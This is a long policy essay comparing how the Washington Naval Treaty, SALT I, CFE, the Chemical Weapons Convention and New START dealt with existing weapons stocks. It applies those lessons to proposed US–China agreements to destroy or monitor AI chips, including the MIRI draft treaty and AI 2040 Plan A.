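Hughes's proposal put Mutsu among the ships to scrap and listed it as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished. Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned it. The Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported on 19 November that the controversy over Japanese strength increasingly centred on this ship.

In December Japan accepted the ratio, but Katō pleaded to keep Mutsu because feeling about the ship was intense in Japan. According to the Australian and New Zealand Press Association, Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same and that Japan scrapped older tonnage to make up for keeping Mutsu. Japan gave up Settsu, a ten-year-old battleship that the American plan would have let it keep.

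Swapping one battleship for another made little difference to Japan's total tonnage, but Hughes explained in the official statement in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies* that it made a considerable difference in efficiency. Mutsu gave Japan a second "post-Jutland" ship, one whose design drew on the 1916 naval battle. The United States had one such ship, and Britain had only Hood, which Hughes considered partly post-Jutland.

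So the United States and Britain received new ships as well. The United States could complete two battleships that were about 90% finished, which Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, identifies as Colorado and West Virginia, in return for scrapping two older ships, North Dakota and Delaware. Britain could build two from scratch and would scrap four older ships once the new ones were ready. The United States and Britain would then have three post-Jutland ships each, and Japan would have two.

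The ceilings rose too. The original plan allowed the United States and Britain 500,000 tons each, according to The Spectator (1921), and the final figure was 5% higher. Japan's ceiling rose in proportion.

The dispute benefited Britain, which gained the right to build two new battleships. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, told reporters that Japan had been justified in objecting to the loss of its latest and greatest ship. He also welcomed the new British ships and the work they would bring to Britain's shipyards.

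The episode weakens the claim that existing strength is a measure everyone can see, because the parties disagreed about whether Mutsu was finished. The treaty also counted old and new tons equally, but its negotiators clearly gave older ships less weight. They let Britain keep more tonnage than the United States for the time being because many British ships were older. Because Japan kept Mutsu, they also approved four modern ships for Britain and the United States between them.

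### Competition moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to apply the same ratio to smaller ships. The plan in Harding and Hughes would have limited cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with separate limits on submarines. A navy over its limit could have kept the surplus until its ships were due for replacement, a much more lenient rule than the one for battleships.

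After Britain failed to get submarines abolished, its delegates refused to limit the cruisers, destroyers and other vessels that hunt them. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, recorded their argument that Germany had kept an average of only nine or ten submarines at a time near the British coast during the war, but Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them. A ratio between fleets of the same type would not have accounted for that need.

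The final treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but put no limit on how many a navy could build. During the 1920s, navies that could not build battleships competed in cruisers instead, and many of the ships they built were close to the maximum size. The cruiser race was still cheaper than a battleship race, and navies kept to the limits on capital ships. The Spectator's *Naval Limitation*, written around the time of the 1927 Geneva conference, reported that the parties had observed those limits and now wanted to discuss other types of ship.

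The Geneva conference failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 finally limited them, and also extended the pause in battleship building. In its text, reproduced on NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed not to lay down the replacement capital ships that the Washington treaty would have allowed between 1931 and 1936.

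### Japan rejects the ratio

By the early 1930s many Japanese naval officers regarded a permanent 60% ratio as humiliating as well as dangerous, and opponents of the London treaty had made revision a popular cause. In preliminary talks with Britain and the United States in 1934, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all three navies, but the other two countries refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

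Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The agreement that followed was among only the United States, France and Britain (reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

It is hard to say how much the ratio was to blame for Japan's withdrawal. The political influence of Japan's armed forces had grown, and they might have rejected any limit that interfered with their plans. But a share based on a country's strength in one year will fit less well as industries and ambitions change. The Washington treaty let a party call a conference if circumstances affected its naval security, and provided for another after eight years to consider technical developments. Any change still needed mutual agreement, so the states with larger shares could refuse it, and Japan's other option was to leave. The ratio held for about 14 years, which may be a respectable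 record for an arms treaty or may show that the ratio suited Japan only until it was ready to compete.

### SALT I: freezing launchers built or under construction

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union used existing holdings more simply. The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 let each side keep what it had and finish what it was already building, without setting a ratio or requiring equal percentage cuts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) describes it as a five-year freeze on land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) and missiles on submarines.

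The agreement's text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, forbade either side to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Work could continue on launchers already under active construction on the day of signature. The two delegations had agreed to observe the obligations from the day they signed, so neither side was to use the five weeks before 1 July to start more launchers. For submarines, the limit was the number of launchers operational or under construction on the day of signature.

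The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty counted half-built battleships when they worked out the shares, then scrapped most of them. The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement instead let the United States and the Soviet Union complete half-built silos, which favoured the Soviet Union because it had the larger building programme.

The agreement contained no totals for ICBM launchers. On the usual American estimates, the position was as follows:

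| Launchers built or under construction | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

The Soviet Union thus had about 38% more launchers, and the freeze kept that lead in place.

### Trading old launchers for new ones

The United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they retired one old launcher for each one added. The retired launchers had to be ICBM launchers of types deployed before 1964 or launchers on older submarines. Each side's total stayed the same, but the Soviet Union could replace 210 old launchers with modern ones at sea and the United States only 54. Each side had to start dismantling an old launcher when the replacement submarine began its sea trials.

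A rule that lets countries replace old weapons with new ones makes obsolete weapons more valuable. Under SALT I, a missile from the early 1960s might be of little use in a war, but as long as it stood in its launcher, its owner could exchange it for a new submarine-launched missile. The Washington treaty similarly let countries replace worn-out battleships, but only after 20 years. SALT I had no such minimum age, so a country could make the exchange as soon as it had a submarine ready.

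The parties did restrict some improvements to land-based launchers. Neither could turn a launcher for light or older missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, or increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10–15%. Making a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper would increase its volume by about half. The two sides also failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile, so the American delegation could only announce its own definition and say it expected the Soviet side to take account of it.

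### Why warheads could still multiply

SALT I expressly allowed the parties to modernise and replace their missiles. A country could therefore replace a missile carrying one warhead with one carrying three without changing its launcher total. The United States was already doing this with its Minuteman III missiles. By 1975 it had 550 of them, which could carry a total of 1,650 warheads.

Neither government had tried very hard to ban missiles with multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but attached a demand for on-site inspection that Moscow was sure to refuse. This ban would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet Union, which had yet to test such a missile successfully, proposed a ban on production and deployment that left it free to keep testing and catch up. A ban on deployment would also have been hard to verify, because satellites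 could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

This was a more serious gap than the one left for cruisers in 1922, because additional warheads made the limited launchers themselves more powerful. Cruisers were separate ships that other navies could see and count.

### The American objection to unequal totals

Senator Henry Jackson led the criticism in Washington. He objected that the United States had signed an agreement giving the Soviet Union more launchers on land and at sea, and that larger Soviet missiles could eventually carry more warheads. He thought a temporary American lead in technology would not make up for a lasting disadvantage in numbers.

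The Nixon administration replied that launchers were only part of the balance. The United States had far more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and roughly twice as many warheads. It also had no plans to build more launchers during the five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so the Soviet lead would probably have grown without a freeze.

The Soviet government also thought the terms were unfair. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's NATO allies had missile submarines too and that the United States could base its own abroad. He said the higher Soviet submarine limit only partly made up for this, and claimed a Soviet right to more submarines if the allies built beyond those they already had or had begun. The American delegation rejected the argument. Like Katō in 1921, Semenov cited geography to justify a larger share than a simple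 count would give.

Both governments could tolerate the imbalance partly because it was temporary. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the agreement essentially a "holding action", and under the agreement's terms, its limits would not prejudice the terms of a later treaty. The administration's defence was strongest over those five years. It weakened as the Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, because its larger number of launchers then allowed it more warheads too.

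Congress approved the agreement on 30 September 1972 through a joint resolution, reprinted in the American Society of International Law's *United States: Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973). At Jackson's insistence, the resolution asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

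## Removing the surplus to reach a common ceiling

A common ceiling would have met Congress's demand, because it sets the same limit for every party or bloc and requires anyone above it to remove the surplus. Equal numbers are easier to defend as fair than a ratio of 10 to 6, which is partly why Japan asked for a common upper limit in 1934 and why Pakistan has called for equal stocks of fissile material. Removal also slows breakout. A state that leaves an agreement can drive a tank out of storage the same week, but if it has cut the tank up, it has to build another, which gives its rivals time to respond.

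Suppose States A and B agree on a ceiling of 400 units. A has 1,000 and must remove 600, while B has 100 and may add 300. Once A has finished, the gap has fallen from 900 units to 300 and the ratio from 10:1 to 4:1. If B can then build or buy 50 units a year, it reaches the ceiling in six years. If it has no factories and nobody will sell to it, it cannot use its right to add 300 units, and A keeps four times as many.

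A ceiling of 100 would make A and B equal without B building anything, but A would have to give up far more. A could also give B 300 units and destroy another 300, which would bring both to 400 immediately, but few states would arm a rival.

### Equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The main example is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which Simonet (2025) calls the largest and most complex conventional arms control agreement in history. NATO's 16 members and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered five kinds of weapon that an army would need for a surprise attack and applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains.

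The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* gives the holdings that the two blocs declared at signature and the cuts that followed from them:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each bloc | NATO held | Warsaw Pact held | NATO to remove | Warsaw Pact to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
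| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | none | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | none | none |

NATO's cuts are larger than its surplus because its members set their own limits below the ceilings. Even so, the Warsaw Pact had to remove 34,665 weapons, or 31% of what it had declared, while NATO had to remove only 12,914. Most of NATO's share was East German equipment acquired when Germany reunified six weeks earlier. Excluding those weapons, NATO had to destroy only about 3,700, or 6% of its arsenal, according to an analysis reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

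Soviet officers thought their president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had conceded too much. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023) reports that they had wanted cuts in naval forces, where NATO was ahead. They had a point, because the fairness of a common ceiling depends on which weapons it covers. The treaty set equal limits on tanks and artillery, in which the Warsaw Pact led, but none on warships.

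The members of each bloc divided its total among themselves. The treaty text, available from the Federation of American Scientists, limited any single state to 13,300 tanks, about a third of the two blocs' combined total, to stop one country from taking nearly all of its bloc's total. The Soviet Union took 13,150, almost two-thirds of the Warsaw Pact's share. A state could later raise its limit if allies lowered theirs to make room, but it could not simply claim an ally's unused allowance.

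Each state had 40 months to remove its surplus. It had to complete 25% of its cuts in each category within 16 months and 60% within 28 months.

### What counted as removal

A state could destroy a surplus tank, convert it for civilian use, put it on static display or use it as a target. The stricter rules for artillery did not allow civilian conversion. Some aircraft and helicopters could become ground training aids, and a state could reclassify certain trainer aircraft and multi-purpose helicopters after modifying them. Foreign inspectors could watch the work, and the host had no right to refuse them.

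Moving surplus tanks into storage did not count as removing them, because stored tanks still counted toward the ceiling. Each bloc could keep up to 20,000 tanks, of which at most 16,500 could be in active units. The rest had to stay in designated storage sites, behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking any out, which gave other countries some warning before the tanks returned to service.

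After the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990, moving weapons to another region did not count as a reduction either. Each state had to remove at least the difference between its new limit and the holdings it had declared at signature or when the treaty entered into force, whichever was larger. A state that shipped a surplus tank to Asia in 1991 therefore still had to destroy a tank. Weapons that had left Europe before the signing date were not counted.

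### The weapons beyond the Urals

In a June 1991 statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Statements*, the Soviet representative said that the Soviet Union had withdrawn 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the day the treaty was signed. About half of the tanks had gone to units in the east and the rest into storage.

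Without these transfers, the Soviet Union would have had about 37,000 tanks in Europe and needed to remove nearly 24,000 to meet the limit of 13,150. Instead, it had to remove about 7,600. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the cuts proposed when the talks began would have removed about 60% of the Warsaw Pact's weapons in Europe, roughly twice the share that the final treaty required.

The transfers were legal, because no one had yet signed the treaty. They were not entirely secret either, since the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had listed the equipment in a letter to his American counterpart five weeks before the signing. Soviet diplomats said the weapons came from units that were leaving Eastern Europe or that Gorbachev had decided to cut anyway, which was surely true of some of them. But the official figures that the parties exchanged in Vienna the day before the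 signing surprised Western governments. The Federation of American Scientists records that American officials put the discrepancy at 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection had also dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, because many units no longer had any equipment that the treaty covered.

Moscow had also reassigned some weapons that were still in Europe. It put three army divisions under the naval infantry, created a coastal defence force with 813 tanks, and claimed that the treaty did not apply to naval units. No other party accepted this claim, and several governments suspended ratification.

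The Soviet Union settled both disputes with two pledges on 14 June 1991. In the first, which was legally binding, it agreed to limit the weapons in its naval units and to remove an equal number on top of its existing cuts, including 933 tanks. In the second, which was only a political commitment, it promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, and not to store the rest in sets ready for use by whole military units. The United States and the other signatories accepted the terms the same day.

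The second pledge covered 14,500 weapons, a quarter of those that had crossed the Urals. Inspectors had no right to visit, so NATO had to rely on satellites. By late 1995 Russia had destroyed 1,141 of the 6,000 tanks, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Colonel-General Dmitri Kharchenko announced at that time that Russia could not afford to meet the deadline. He added that the weapons posed no threat because exposure to the weather and lack of maintenance had ruined them.

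According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, Russia accepted a new deadline of 2000 and agreed to leave the hatches and engine covers of weathered tanks open and to let foreign experts examine the tanks before they were scrapped. It later received permission to temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in place of tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia finished destroying the 6,000 tanks in June 2003, seven and a half years after the original deadline.

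The episode can support either side of the argument about common ceilings. The Soviet Union avoided most of the destruction that an earlier counting date would have required, but it no longer had those tanks within easy reach of Germany, which was NATO's main concern. For a weapon whose location matters less, moving the surplus out of the counted area would achieve almost nothing.

### What the treaty achieved, and how it ended

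The reductions inside Europe went much better, even though the Soviet Union broke up before they began. In May 1992 eight successor states met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet allowance. Their *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 1992) allowed Russia 6,400 tanks, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800. Moldova and the three Caucasus states shared 870, and Kazakhstan could keep none in the small part of its territory that the treaty covered.

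Dividing the obligation to destroy weapons was harder. In December 1992 the new states' declared cuts fell 1,789 tanks short of the Soviet total. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, wanted credit for tanks lost in battle, but the treaty did not allow it. Nobody wanted to claim the broken equipment that departing Russian troops had left behind.

When the 40 months ended in November 1995, both groups were below every ceiling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels* lists 14,156 tanks for NATO and 19,061 for the eastern states. A few countries were still over their national limits. Belarus had 2,320 tanks, and Azerbaijan had 835 armoured vehicles against a Tashkent limit of 220. Total holdings had fallen by 64,854 weapons in just over three years, partly because American forces took their equipment home. Estimates of how many weapons the treaty helped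 to destroy range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

The treaty's larger problem was that it set equal limits for two blocs, one of which had dissolved. Former Warsaw Pact countries kept their allowances when they joined NATO. Each bloc had started with a limit of 78,800 weapons, but by January 2007, according to the Arms Control Association, the NATO members in the treaty could hold 101,697 in total and Russia could hold 28,216.

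In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the bloc ceilings with national and territorial ones. NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended its participation in December 2007. Russia had also complained for years about special limits on its northern and southern flanks, which restricted where it could put tanks on its own territory.

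Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It cited NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement. NATO replied that its members could not keep observing a treaty that Russia did not. Sullivan (2023) announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that the United States would suspend its obligations from 7 December.

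How much the ceilings were to blame for this is open to dispute. *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020) concludes that Russia left mainly because it wanted to dominate its neighbours and increasingly used its army to do so. No allocation of tanks would have solved that, but a treaty with a ceiling for each bloc still needed a rule for countries that changed sides, and this one had none.

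### Chemical weapons: a common ceiling of zero

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, set the ceiling at zero. That removed the problem of State B's unused allowance, because no state could build up to the limit. It also required the states with the largest stocks to destroy everything, which took them far longer than the convention allowed.

Eight countries eventually declared stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. For the most dangerous category, the convention required each owner to destroy 1% within three years of the convention taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. It allowed one extension of up to five years, to April 2012. A state could not meet its obligation by giving the weapons to someone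 else, dumping them at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. Each state also had to pay for the destruction and for the inspectors who checked it.

Albania, South Korea and India had finished destroying their chemical weapons by 2009. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the last permissible date. The delay does not seem to have come from a wish to keep the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. But American law prohibited moving the weapons between states, so the army needed a separate plant at each of nine sites, and people living nearby objected to incinerators. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and the United States and other countries paid for part of its programme.

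Other parties tolerated the delay because inspectors could see how much remained and both owners kept destroying their stocks. Chips would be much easier to destroy than nerve gas, since they could be shredded without producing fumes that neighbours would object to. The obstacle would be that owners want to keep their chips.

### New START and the warheads in storage

New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, also set common ceilings, but its rules on removal were much more lenient. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 700 of those missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Both sides had seven years to meet these limits.

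A party could remove a launcher from the count by converting it instead of destroying it. The United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines and modified 41 B-52 bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it could not confirm these changes were irreversible. Conversion is harder to verify than destruction because a submarine with disabled tubes looks the same from outside as one with working tubes.

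The warhead limit left more room for a quick reversal. A warhead counted only while it was on a deployed missile (each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry), so a party could comply by moving warheads from its missiles to a bunker, where no inspector counted them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia's military stockpile holds about 4,400 warheads, nearly three times the treaty limit, although that figure includes shorter-range weapons the treaty did not cover.

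Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia and the United States can now put stored warheads back on missiles that have room for them. This would take months or a few years, while replacing an arsenal would take decades. The CFE Treaty counted stored tanks because they too could be returned to service quickly.

### Destroying chips

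Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that the United States and China could each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of capability. He thinks a well-run agreement that kept the chips for safety research and ordinary business would probably be better, but that destroying them would be easier to enforce. To enforce a limit on how chips are used, inspectors have to keep checking what runs on them, possibly for decades, whereas they only have to see a chip destroyed once.

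He also assumes that each side would know roughly how many chips the other has. He expects intelligence agencies to get within about 5%, which looks optimistic when published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of three. Larger cuts require more accurate counts. If a country hides 5% of its chips and destroys half of the rest, it keeps 52.5% of its original stock instead of 50%, which hardly matters. If the agreed cut is 90%, it keeps 14.5% instead of 10%, which is 45% more than it should have.

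Removing an equal fraction of each country's stock would produce proportional shares, like those in the Washington Naval Treaty, rather than a common ceiling. China would have the same reason to resent those shares as Japan did. If the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, a common ceiling of 2 million would require the United States to destroy 12.4 million, or 86% of its stock, and China to destroy none. A higher ceiling would let the United States keep more of its stock, but would give China an allowance it could use only by making or importing more chips.

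The breakout argument also depends on whether chip factories remain. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues consider the objection that if existing chips survive, a country that broke the agreement could move too fast for others to stop it. They say that if governments decommissioned those chips, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, but this estimate assumes that governments also decommission the chip supply chain.

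Without a production cap, destroying chips would cause a much shorter delay, of less than a year. The world's stock has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, the industry would replace half of today's stock in about five months and 90% of it in about eight.

Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running under inspection rather than decommission them, so that people could go on using today's AI models. They are optimistic that verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to prevent a breakout.

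If a chip ceiling counted chips by country, American companies, which already have data centres abroad, could ship their surplus to a state outside the agreement, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals. Distance gave NATO some protection from those tanks, but it would give China very little from the chips, because their owners could still use them over the internet. Counting chips by owner would prevent this, as long as a company could not sell its surplus to a friendly foreign firm and rent it back.

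### Civilian use and compensation

The loss of civilian use is the main reason to doubt that the arms cases apply to chips. A surplus tank has few peacetime uses except as scrap, and chemical weapons have none. Highly enriched uranium is more like a chip because it can become reactor fuel, but nobody has an equivalent process that would prevent a chip from training a dangerous model while keeping it useful to a hospital. Even old chips do useful work, and destroying them would raise the price of computing for everyone who rents it.

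Owners would offer their oldest chips first. Measuring the surplus in H100-equivalents would prevent the worst abuse, because a company would have to give up many old chips to make up for one new one. But old chips use more electricity for the same work, so the company would still lose less than if it gave up new chips with the same H100-equivalent total.

At MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, replacing the 12.4 million in the example would cost roughly $390 billion. Their true value is probably lower, since newer chips provide more computing per dollar and older ones have lost value, but destroying them would still be a very large loss.

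Under the chemical weapons rule, each state pays to destroy its own weapons. This settles who pays between countries, but not what a government owes the private companies that own most of the chips. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the companies would surely argue that compulsory destruction qualifies. The government might reply that it was removing a danger to the public, which it has sometimes been allowed to do without paying. Litigation over this could easily last longer than 40 months.

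A government could reduce the bill by dividing its national ceiling into allowances that companies could trade, much as members of a CFE bloc could raise and lower their limits by agreement. Companies with the least profitable chips would then sell their allowances and scrap the hardware, and the buyers would pay part of the cost. The companies as a group would still have 86% less computing power, which would give them a strong incentive to lobby against ratification.

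## Keeping existing chips under monitoring

Chip owners would have less reason to lobby against an agreement that let them keep their hardware. They would only have to accept inspections and limits on how the chips are used. A data centre could keep running today's AI models for its customers, but its owner could not use it to train a far more capable one.

Scher and colleagues compare this monitoring to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which let countries without nuclear weapons keep nuclear material and facilities for peaceful use. The approach also gives governments a reason to join, because under the MIRI draft only members could run AI chips in large numbers.

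Under monitoring, States A and B would keep their unequal stocks of 1,000 and 100 units. If neither may train a powerful new model, A's larger stock lets it serve more customers but doesn't put it ahead in developing AI. If the agreement collapses, A can immediately train with ten times as much computing power as B. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors notice a breach quickly and whether other states can stop it.

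Two detailed proposals take this approach. MIRI published its draft in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Both begin with a deal between the United States and China and would put almost all existing chips under inspection. MIRI's draft would let governments limit the world's stock of chips to modest growth, while in Plan A the stock grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040.

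### Declaring chips under the MIRI draft

Article V of the draft covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, work on a task together, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than an internet connection outside a data centre provides. A cluster is also covered if it has more memory than 16 H100s, so nobody could avoid the rule by using slow chips with a lot of memory. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would count as a covered cluster.

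Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips in the meantime would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the transfer.

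The 120-day deadline is much shorter than the 40 months the CFE Treaty gave its members to remove their surplus, but most owners would only have to declare their chips, since large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. The owner of a small cluster might have to ship it to a bigger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues admit that this could take longer if the bigger sites had to add space. They also consider a staged timetable, with ten days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. Inspectors would find that easier to manage, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide their chips.

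Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction. Without this rule, a country could report 10,000 chips as scrap and secretly install them somewhere else. Owners would not be allowed to destroy chips on their own, or to sell parts from them without permission.

The draft's limits on training explain why the line is at 16. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and above 10^24 the draft bans it, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so an undeclared cluster just under the line could exceed the limit for unapproved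 training within a couple of weeks but would take far longer to reach the ban.

This protection would weaken as people found better ways to train models. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would soon have to look for single chips. MIRI therefore proposes restricting much of AI research as well, which its researchers concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

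Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Article VII allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables between its chips could run models for customers but not train them. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Security features built into the chips could later replace some of this monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect these features to take two to five years to develop, but they hope engineers could fit them to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where those chips were.

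### Models trained before the agreement

Trained models, like chips, would already exist on the agreement's first day. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, a scale the MIRI draft would forbid for new models. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of many of these models, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

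The draft therefore lets people keep using the old models but limits how much further they can train them. Each further training run on a model that predates the agreement could use at most 10^23 operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so a run to improve it could use only about 2% as many.

The rule grandfathers old models with a condition. They may exceed the limit for new models, but further training is capped at a tenth of what a new model may receive from scratch. The lower cap makes sense because an old model already has most of its abilities, and a modest amount of training could add dangerous ones. The rule still favours early movers, so developers would have a strong reason to finish large models before the agreement took effect. A company that finished a very large model the week before could sell access to it for years, while a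 company that finished a week later would have broken the law.

The limit on old models is also easier to evade than the one on new models. A group with a downloaded model and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the old-model limit of 10^23 operations in about 73 days, while reaching the new-model limit of 10^24 would take two years. Because the draft caps each run rather than a model's lifetime total, a developer could also ask to do several runs in succession. The inspectors would presumably refuse, since any run above 10^22 operations needs their approval.

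### New chips and the limit on production

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that such monitoring is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three firms dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips require. China's growing domestic industry is the main exception.

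Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the agreement's executive council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join, build up a chip industry and leave.

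The council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. The stated aim is to allow replacements and a "modest expansion" but prevent members from stockpiling chips that would shorten the time to superintelligence after a breakout. The draft gives no figure, and the council decides by consensus, so either government could block a limit. If one did, and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 18 times as many monitored H100-equivalents after three years, making an already quick breakout much quicker. The limit therefore matters more than its place as an optional power in the last paragraph of Article VI suggests.

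### How Plan A brings existing chips under control

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with supplements on how each part would work. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Ryan Greenblatt, who has separately suggested destroying chips.

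The deal is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check for itself that the other is complying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and send both new and existing chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side's auditors could inspect the other's whitesites. The equipment to monitor what happens inside them would take one or two years to get ready.

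The governments would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following the manufacturers' sales records. Alexander cites an estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects that they would find 98.5% of these chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the similar figure of about 99% is the share of AI computing power in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures are estimates, and in *Additional research for Plan A* the team calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and adds that many of its members had different intuitions.

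A missing 1.5% would be 30,000 chips if China has 2 million H100-equivalents, and 216,000 for an American stock of 14.4 million. On the assumptions that MIRI used for its 16-chip clusters, 30,000 H100s could take about nine hours to perform the 10^24 operations that its draft bans. Plan A can tolerate this because it lets the monitored projects keep advancing, so a secret project with a fixed number of chips falls further behind them. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason it aims to finish by about 2040. The same hidden stock would be a much more serious problem under MIRI's draft, which might have to stay in force for several decades.

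### Why capacity keeps growing, and who gets it

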